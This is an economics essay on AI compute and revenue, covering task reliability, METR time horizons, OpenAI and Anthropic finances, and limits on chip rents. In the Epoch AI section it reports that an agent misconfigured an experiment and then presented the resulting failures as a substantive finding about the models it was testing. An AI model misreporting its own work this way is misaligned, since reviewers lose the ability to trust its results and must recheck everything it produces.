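At a 98% success rate, nobody would use the model for this job even if the compute were free. At 99% it is barely worth using, and less than one point more makes each attempt worth nearly nine times as much. Returns then diminish, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The value of each attempt can jump once more if the buyer trusts the model enough to stop checking its work, which saves the other $30.

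Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. They can finish longer jobs because they can notice and fix their mistakes. But an agent that misunderstands the assignment may get every step wrong, however carefully it does each one.

Prediction error falls too slowly to produce such leaps on its own. If failures per step fell in proportion to prediction error, ten times the training compute would let a model finish jobs only about 12% longer. Faster growth has to come from something else, such as training a model directly on whether it completed a task or giving it tools to check its work.

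AI research itself may be an example of increasing returns. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a moderate rise in models' scores on a general capability index recently led to a large rise in the useful research labour they supply. Davidson was responding to a study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. The published version of the study is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of it. A capability index also has no natural unit, so it's hard to say what counts as a moderate rise.

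### How long a task can a model finish?

METR also measures something close to the number of steps in the example. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

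Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. METR (2026) estimated that the earlier trend, from 2019 to 2025, was slower, doubling around every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The human times are least reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities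 (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR has since added longer tasks.

Even if the figures are right, a tenfold longer horizon needn't bring in ten times the revenue, because most buyers want a success rate above 50%. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success is only about 9 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. For work that nobody will check, the 99% horizon may be the relevant one.

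A user can also work around a model's short time horizon by splitting a long project into pieces. Someone who gives a model a week's work in two-hour parts already gets most of the benefit, so a model that can do the whole week's work at once saves them only the effort of splitting and recombining it. That saving may be much larger for a manager with fifty projects than for one with two.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early trend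 in horizons may reflect this flat stretch.

METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much paid work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks its staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's best figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a wider gap at 80% success, where estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

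Naam's ratios rely on estimated METR horizons, which Naam inferred from each model's score on another index. Staff may also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. Still, the direction is the same in both companies' data, and buyers pay for the messy kind of work.

METR found a similar weakness in tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI likewise found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics.

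### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and has graded them by the standard it sets for employees. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of that standard on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

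Some of the mistakes would have had serious consequences if missed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who knew the subject would have to read the whole report closely to catch that, which would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

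A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. The best average was well above the previous month's, if the two rounds are comparable, but no model met the employee standard on any task, so there was still no task that Epoch could simply hand over.

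It isn't quite zero if one counts the basic charting task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow one by one as models become good enough at each. If they're right, the economic effect will come in jumps for any single employer but more smoothly across the economy, because models will become good enough at different tasks in different months.

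AI agents can already do a small but growing share of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as the professional who was paid for them. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, reached 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. That is about a sixfold increase, but clients would still have preferred the professional's work on about five projects out of six.

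The parts of a job that AI can't do also limit the value of the parts it can. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. Suppose it takes up 40% of someone's hours. If AI makes that part twice as fast, the person gets 25% more done. Making it ten times as fast raises the gain to 56%, and making it instantaneous raises it only to 67%, because the other 60% of the work still takes as long as before.

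As AI spreads to more of a job, the last tasks it takes over are worth the most. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, a person's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Going from 50% to 60% of the job raises output from 2 times the original to 2.5 times, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 times to 20. A model that does every task could replace the worker, with much larger effects on what a chip-hour might be worth.

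OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how the company's staff use agents, reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to increase as quickly, because research has too many other bottlenecks.

### What users gain and what labs earn

Merali's experiments measured the gain to users, and a lab may collect very little of it. In the 2025 study, a model raised a participant's earnings by $1.06 a minute, or about $64 an hour. Suppose that in an hour of such work a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 50,000. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, the lab would receive $2.80. The user, or the user's employer, would keep more than 95% of the gain, a share economists call consumer surplus.

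A lab can't raise its price to $60, because the customer would switch to another model. If a rival's model would have saved the same user $60 an hour and costs almost nothing, Fable is worth at most about $4 an hour more than that model, however much the user gains from having AI at all. The price a lab can charge depends on how much better its model is than the best cheap alternative. When every lab trains on ten times the compute, users may gain a great deal without any lab being able to charge more.

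How much the lead is worth depends on the work. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same point about whole industries in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They write that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven. Their benchmark therefore leaves out fields such as government and real estate and focuses on those where they think the strongest models are worth most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

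Price and value can move in opposite directions. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, yet Anthropic sells it for considerably less. Anthropic also offers a version that gives the same answers 2.5 times as fast for double the price, and some users will pay for it. If someone's time costs $100 an hour, a six-minute wait costs $10, which can easily be more than the price of the tokens.

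Labs also don't keep everything they collect, because in a chip shortage part of it goes to chip owners as scarcity rent.

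## Is AI revenue growing faster than compute?

If better models earn more from the same chips, a lab's revenue should grow faster than its compute. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute from 2024 until the middle of 2026. OpenAI's revenue and compute have grown at about the same pace since 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute grew faster than its revenue, though part of that increase came from higher compute prices.

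Labs usually report annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above its revenue over the past twelve months. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate of more than $20 billion, but its audited revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### OpenAI's revenue and power grew together

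In January, OpenAI's finance chief reported that the company's compute and revenue had each roughly tripled every year (Friar 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Friar measured compute by the electrical power of the data centres behind it.

| Year | Power (gigawatts) | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
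| 2025 | 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar rounded the figures, and 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the first row could be off by a quarter. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so revenue per unit of computation probably fell a little.

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of computation. A revenue run rate of $20 billion works out to about $1.34 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour at its low in October 2025, so OpenAI's revenue would not have covered the market rent on that many H100s. OpenAI used much of the compute to train future models or serve people who pay nothing.

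According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its annual revenue run rate had also reached $50 billion by autumn 2026, but that was only two and a half times its level in December 2025.

### Anthropic's revenue pulled away

Anthropic's record is more detailed because the company had to publish accounts before listing its shares. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, extended those accounts to the end of September. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) provides the yearly figures below, and Sacra's *Anthropic* provides the quarterly ones. The 2024 figures were calculated from the 2025 growth rates, and some quarterly figures by subtraction, so those are approximate.

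| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.4 | 2.4 | $0.16 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and its compute spending grew threefold. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was thirteen times that of the same period in 2025, and compute spending was a little over four times. The accounts up to June support the common summary in mid-2026, that Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year while a lab's compute only triples.

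A lab's spending can quadruple because it uses four times as much compute, or because it uses twice as much at twice the price. Power figures would help distinguish these cases, but few are available for Anthropic. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* puts Anthropic's capacity for 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts. Its revenue run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion, or about $6.4 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10.5 billion for OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 probably came from closing that gap.

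### Where a lab's revenue comes from

Some simple accounting separates the ways in which revenue can outgrow compute. Let C be the lab's compute and p the price it pays per unit of computation, so that its whole compute bill is p·C. If the lab spends a share s of that bill on inference, serving its customers costs p·C·s. The gross margin on inference, m, is the share of revenue left after that cost:

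m = (revenue − p·C·s) / revenue

Rearranging gives

revenue = p · C · s / (1 − m)

A lab with a compute bill of $10 billion, 40% of it for inference, and a margin of 60% has revenue of $4 billion divided by 0.4, or $10 billion. For revenue to grow faster than C, the lab must pay more per unit of compute, move compute from training to inference, or widen its margin. (The formula treats inference compute as the only direct cost of a sale. Payments to cloud partners are another.)

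A wider margin can greatly increase the revenue a lab earns from the same compute. When the margin rises from 40% to 80%, the cost of inference falls from 60% of revenue to 20%, so the same compute supports three times the revenue. Repeating this gets harder as the margin approaches 100%. For revenue to grow tenfold again the next year on three times the compute, with p and s unchanged, the cost of inference must fall by a further factor of 3.3, from 20% of revenue to 6%, which means a margin of 94%. Another such year would require a margin of 98.2%.

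The lab could spread the burden across the other terms. Each row below the first gives a way to reach ten times the revenue on three times the compute:

| | Price of compute, p | Share for inference, s | Margin, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Margin does all the work | 1 | 50% | 94% |
| Price does all the work | 3.3 | 50% | 80% |
| A mixture | 1.67 | 60% | 88% |

A rising inference share can't keep revenue growing faster than compute on its own. Raising the share from 50% to 100% would only double revenue, and the lab would have to stop training new models.

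A lab also can't raise its revenue just by paying more for chips. If the price of compute doubles while customers pay the same for tokens, a lab with an 80% margin sees the cost of serving $100 of sales rise from $20 to $40, and its margin falls to 60%. In the formula, p and 1 − m both double, so they cancel and revenue doesn't change. Revenue rises with the price of compute only if customers are willing to pay more for what the chips produce. The higher compute price then gives chip owners part of the gain.

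### What changed at Anthropic

Dividing revenue by the compute bill, p·C, gives s/(1 − m), the last column of Anthropic's table. Before Anthropic filed its accounts, Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference, with a gross margin of 40%. Those estimates put s, inference's share of compute spending, at about 40% and the ratio at 0.66, close to the 0.63 from the accounts.

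Both s and m seem to have risen after that. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from May, estimates that Anthropic's inference margin rose from 38% to over 70% in the first four months of 2026, while its run rate grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. That is growth by a factor of 4.9. The wider margin accounts for a factor of about 2.1, so annualised spending on inference must have grown about 2.4 times, from $5.6 billion to $13.2 billion. Anthropic's total compute spending less than doubled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On these numbers, inference went from just under half of that spending to about three-fifths, though the dates don't line up exactly and the margins are an outside estimate.

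Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and that share has probably risen since. Labs are reluctant to let it rise far because that leaves less compute for training.

Nishball and colleagues attribute the wider margin mainly to lower production costs. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, but the cost of producing a token fell even faster as Blackwell chips replaced older ones and the software improved. In one public benchmark, better software alone raised a single chip's output from about 1,000 tokens a second to 14,000. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised the average price per token despite the Opus price cut.

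### Does AI have economies of scale?

A company has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it sells more. AI labs seem to be a strong example because training is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. A firm that hires more people, by contrast, has to train each of them. If a lab spends $4 billion on training, that takes all of its revenue when it sells $4 billion of tokens, but only a tenth when it sells $40 billion.

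However, labs keep raising the fixed cost of training and research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute for these at $4.1 billion in 2025, or 89 cents per dollar of revenue. If inference took 60% of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, the remaining 40% cost about $3.9 billion, nearly as much in three months as in all of 2025, but only 23 cents per dollar of revenue. On that assumption, the cost per dollar of revenue fell, consistent with the argument, but by much less than if Anthropic had kept its training budget fixed.

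OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, but its revenue per gigawatt barely changed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone makes revenue grow faster than compute. OpenAI may well have had economies of scale and used the gains for larger training runs and free users. But if a lab has to keep doing that to stay competitive, its revenue will not outgrow its compute.

Anthropic's figures could have several other explanations, such as a shift of compute from training to inference. Raising inference's share of compute, s, from 40% to 60% multiplies revenue by 1.5 without making anything cheaper.

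Market power is another possible explanation. Cheaper token production helps every lab, and strong competition would have pushed token prices down along with costs. Anthropic's margin nearly doubled instead, so its prices fell more slowly than its costs. Nishball and colleagues think this was partly due to the quality of the best models, since Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model at less than a fifth of Opus's price, put very little pressure on Opus. They also argue that no lab had enough compute to serve the whole market, so none could gain much by undercutting the others. Neither advantage depends on Anthropic's size, and a capable rival or a glut of chips could remove both.

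Anthropic's low starting point also matters, because a company that builds capacity before it has many customers will earn very little revenue per dollar of compute at first and much more later. Some of Anthropic's new customers also switched from OpenAI, which adds nothing to the industry's revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes the effect of switching by adding the two labs' revenue together. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, from $6.5 billion to $30 billion. Compute roughly tripled at both labs in 2025, so their combined revenue outgrew it by a factor of about 1.5. For Anthropic alone, whose run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion, the factor was about three.

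Revenue grew faster than compute across the two labs in 2025, but the gap was about half as wide as in Anthropic's figures, and cheaper tokens could explain much of it. Tokens became cheaper largely because of better chips and software, which smaller companies can also buy or copy.

### Sales through partners

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If a customer pays $100 for Claude in one of these marketplaces, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

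Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who says that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue figure by 6% to 10%. That implies that the cloud providers keep between roughly an eighth and a fifth of what they sell. The difference in method hardly affects the growth rate. Even if all the marketplace sales had begun within a single year, counting them OpenAI's way would reduce growth only from twelvefold to elevenfold.

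The choice of method matters much more for OpenAI. In September 2026, its run rate was widely reported as $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion in October, because the higher figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The correction is probably so large because OpenAI gets nothing from many of these sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue when Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. OpenAI's method therefore leaves out the whole sale, whereas for Anthropic it would leave out only the cloud provider's share.

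If revenue is counted Anthropic's way, the labs were much closer in size than the headlines suggested. But $50 billion is the better figure to compare with compute, because it excludes sales that run on chips Microsoft supplies, and Friar's gigawatt figures probably exclude those chips too.

OpenAI must also pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder, so it has less money left for training than a wide margin on inference would suggest.

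### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* in reporting that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that insiders blame the stall on customers who haven't increased their spending. The weak reception of GPT-6.2 seems to be a large part of the reason. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing quickly and it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. If its compute was growing at the usual threefold a year, it grew about 20% in those two months, so revenue per unit of compute fell by about a sixth.

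Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Collins (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was the first time it had added fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but growth would have been only 52% without them, so they explain little of the slowdown.

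Over the same three months, Anthropic's compute bill grew by 78%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Revenue per unit of computation probably fell less than that, if it fell at all. About half of the third quarter's bill, $5 billion, went on short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, according to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter and paid a premium of about 50% for it in the third, revenue per unit of computation didn't fall, and if the premium was 100%, it rose by about a tenth. A 100% premium is plausible, since CoreWeave's contracts of a few months bring in about twice as much per megawatt as IREN's three-year ones.

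The second quarter may also have been unusually good because SpaceX gave Anthropic a one-time discount on compute. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry quoted by Techopedia, thought the discount might exceed the profit Anthropic was then projecting. If the discount was worth $1 billion, the ratio at normal prices would have been about $1.76, almost the same as in the third quarter.

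Even with these allowances, revenue is no longer growing faster than compute, as it did in the first half of the year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would grow 2.3-fold in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The two labs' combined run rate grew at nearly the same pace as Anthropic's, from about $105 billion to $130 billion.

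A few months of slower growth may not signal a lasting slowdown. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year since the previous July. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter. You and Bye suggest that this kind of growth may come in spurts, each starting when models become good enough for a new kind of work. ChatGPT increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started a similar spurt at Anthropic. On this view, revenue outgrows compute when models reach such a threshold, and compute catches up while customers are still adopting the new product.

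Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion on compute over the next two decades, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. In the previous year, it spent $21.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $1.62 of revenue for each dollar spent. To maintain that ratio, it would need revenue of about $113 billion, which it could reach if its run rate slightly more than doubled over the year. If revenue grew tenfold again, it would reach about $350 billion, or $5 per dollar of compute. With three-fifths of compute spending going to inference, that would require a gross margin of 88%.

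## How high could the price of compute go?

At today's token prices, a lab with a gross margin of 80% could pay up to five times its present rent before losing money on each sale. That would raise the rent of an H100 from $3.08 an hour to about $15. If one H100 could do the whole job of a well-paid software engineer, employers could afford about $29 an hour. Both figures are upper limits, and the second could be much higher or lower under different assumptions.

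### The argument from wages

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a July 2026 blog post that the rent on a chip could rise to match the cost of the worker it replaces. Suppose a model as good as a human software engineer runs on a single H100, and such an engineer costs $250,000 a year. Renting the chip at $3.08 an hour costs about $27,000 a year, so an employer who rents one instead of hiring saves $223,000. Every employer will therefore want more chips. Because the number of chips is fixed in the short run, employers will bid the rent up to $28.54 an hour, the equivalent of the engineer's annual cost and a little over nine times the present rent.

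Dwarkesh estimated a fifteenfold gap, which implies a rent of $1.90 an hour. That is well below the H100 indices that summer, so most of the difference between a fifteenfold and a ninefold gap comes from his lower starting price.

The argument assumes that one chip does the work of one worker. But large models run on groups of chips that serve many users at once, so the number of chips needed per simulated engineer depends on how much of the group each one uses. On Nvidia's projection for a very large model, an agent writing 50 tokens a second would need about 14 H100s or a single B200. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, the rated speed of 10 to 1,000 H100s. Brains are a weak guide, though, because a model may need far more or far less computation than a person for the same job.

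The argument also counts a year of chip time as a year of human work. An engineer works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a chip that matched the engineer hour for hour and was busy 80% of the time would do the work of three and a half engineers. But someone has to specify and check the chip's work, and the money spent on that can't go toward renting the chip.

Finally, the employer, the lab and the chip's owner compete for shares of the gain. If several labs sell equally good models, competition holds down their fees, and the chip's owner can collect most of the gain. If only one lab has such a model, it only has to pay enough to outbid other users of the chips, and it can keep the rest of the gain.

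The table starts with Dwarkesh's case and then changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Assumption | Highest rent per H100-hour | Multiple of $3.08 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 does one engineer's work each year | $28.54 | 9.3 |
| It keeps an engineer's pace for 80% of all hours | $100 | 32 |
| Each simulated engineer needs ten H100s | $10 | 3.2 |
| Supervision costs a quarter of the work's value | $7.50 | 2.4 |
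| The lab and the employer keep half of the rest | $3.75 | 1.2 |

The values in the lower rows are illustrative, but none is extreme, and together they lower the limit most of the way to the present rent. The number of chips per worker matters most, and nobody can measure it until a model can do the whole job.

### What labs can already pay

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives a reason to expect a lasting compute shortage even if AI doesn't reach the level of a human engineer. In Sequoia's June 2026 podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argued that each new model can do so many more jobs that demand grows faster than the supply of chips. He thought the potential market for Claude Fable 5 was more than twice that for Opus 4.5, released seven or eight months earlier, while the world's compute had not doubled in that time.

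Dylan Patel pointed out that a lab short of chips can rent one at a high price and immediately sell tokens from it at a profit. If the lab's margin is m, it breaks even when rents reach 1/(1 − m) times their present level, which is four times at a margin of 75%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%.

A lab that paid this much for all its chips would have no money left for training, but it could afford to pay this much for a few extra chips while older contracts keep its average price down. Dwarkesh reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 an hour each. A Blackwell chip does at least 2.25 times as much computation as an H100, so this is equivalent to about $5 per H100-hour. The $15.50 an hour that SpaceX charged before cutting its rates is equivalent to about $7 per H100-hour. Large, flexible clusters have thus cost around twice the H100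 index, but no known deal comes near $15 per H100-hour.

Dylan Patel also said the shortage would end if the work that models can do stopped growing faster than compute. He expected companies to add 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and more than 30 in 2027, so useful work has to grow quickly just to keep rents at their current level. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn and the softer rents in November are what one would expect if that growth had slowed, but two months are too few to show whether any slowdown will last.

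### What happens when AI adds millions of workers?

Employers pay $250,000 for a software engineer because engineers are scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a short theoretical note, puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second, equivalent to 10 million H100s. If each of those chips could do an engineer's job, employers would gain 10 million engineers, and 30 million a year later if compute kept growing at its recent pace. Employers would put the first of these engineers on the most valuable projects, and the last might work on software that hardly anyone needs.

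The formula that links the price of compute to its quantity works for labour too. Suppose the amount of software engineering quadruples and nothing else changes:

| Elasticity of demand for engineering | Value of an engineer's year | Rent it would support per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $125,000 | $14.27 |
| 1 | $62,500 | $7.13 |
| 0.5 | $15,625 | $1.78 |

In the last case employers would stop renting chips for extra engineering long before the work had quadrupled, because other users would pay more.

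Dwarkesh doubts that the value would fall so far. Predicting such a fall assumes that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. The same reasoning implies that skilled immigrants lower wages, but economists generally believe that they don't in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises more and invents more.

The comparison with immigration has limits. Immigrants arrive over decades, which gives investment and new businesses time to catch up. They also bring a variety of skills and spend their wages on things other people make. Copies of a model all have the same skills, and they arrive as fast as chips do. Pay in one occupation can also collapse while the economy as a whole gains. Dwarkesh concedes that the shock may be too big and too fast for the usual rule to apply.

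A better reason to expect high rents is that chips can be used outside software. If a model can do many kinds of job, employers will start using new chips for accounting once extra engineering is worth no more than extra accounting. The rent then falls only as fast as the value of the best work still left to people. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so 10 million H100s could replace 0.3% of them if each chip replaced one. With compute tripling every year, it would take more than five years to have enough chips to replace the whole workforce, or more than seven if replacing each worker took ten chips. A model that could do almost any job would therefore keep chips scarce for years, even if software engineers' pay fell sharply.

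That requires AI to do almost any job, including physical ones. One of Dwarkesh's readers objected that software is unusual because nothing physical slows it down. AI might design a drug using only computing time, but people still have to take the drug in a trial, and more chips won't shorten the trial. The reader guessed that a year of an AI engineer's work might sell for $250,000 at first and could then fall to $50,000. At one chip per engineer, the lower price would support a chip rent of $5.71 an hour.

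*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* formalizes the objection. Moravec's paradox is that what people find easy, such as walking or picking things up, often takes machines far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks take enough compute, people will keep doing them for a long time. More of the economy's income then goes to the people doing that scarce work, and less to the owners of chips.

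### Wages might fall to meet the price of compute

The argument from wages treats the engineer's pay as fixed and asks how far rents can rise towards it. Restrepo's model lets both move. In an economy where AI can do any job, no employer pays a person more than the cost of having AI do the same work. For people who compete directly with AI, this gives

wage = price of compute × compute needed for the same work

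Suppose AI can do an engineer's work for a year on one H100. If the rent stays at $3.08 an hour, the engineer earns $27,000 a year. If the rent rises ninefold, the engineer still earns $250,000. Both outcomes satisfy the equation, so it doesn't determine whether wages will fall or rent will rise. That depends on how scarce compute is relative to the work people want done.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, doesn't. Restrepo proves that if AI can eventually do everything and compute grows without limit, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. From that point output grows in proportion to compute, so each extra chip adds as much output as the one before.

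In that economy the price of compute settles at a constant level, however many chips there are. This resolves the worry about the ten-millionth engineer only in the extreme case where compute can supply everything else the economy needs. Otherwise, extra engineers lose value because there isn't enough of everything else to go with them. The model gives no value for the constant, which could be above or below today's price. It also takes the supply of compute as given and leaves out what chips cost to make.

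Restrepo describes two ways the economy could get there. If the algorithms exist but there are too few chips, the price of compute starts high and falls steadily as new chips take on less valuable work. If there are enough chips but the algorithms don't exist yet, the price can jump whenever a model becomes able to do something new. The real path could mix the two. It seemed to in 2026, when chips were already scarce and their rental prices jumped as coding agents improved.

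In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which investors can build more machines. They rank tasks by the computation they need and assume that the least demanding are automated first. In two of their scenarios, machines can eventually do every task, after twenty years in one and five in the other. Output grows ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages also collapse there, then recover once investment catches up and labour is scarce again.

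Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first, then the same return as any other capital once investors have built enough of it. At the costs worked out earlier, a B200 earning that ordinary return would rent for around $2.70 to $3.35 an hour, less than half its rental price in late November. Wages can therefore keep rents high only until supply catches up, though Korinek and Suh add that this may take a long time.

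In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus studied whether computing takes a larger or smaller share of income as it becomes abundant. The answer depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, if compute grows by a factor g relative to everything else, its relative price is multiplied by g^(−1/σ) and its income relative to everything else's is multiplied by g^(1 − 1/σ).

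If compute grows tenfold and substitution is easy (σ = 2), the price of compute falls by 68% and its relative income triples. If substitution is hard (σ = 0.5), the price falls by 99% and compute's relative income falls by 90%. Farming's relative income also fell when food became plentiful. More compute lowers the price in both cases, so the price can rise only if AI keeps becoming useful for new work. Nordhaus's tests suggested that the economy was not close to the explosive growth that easy substitution could bring, but they used data from before the current generation of AI.

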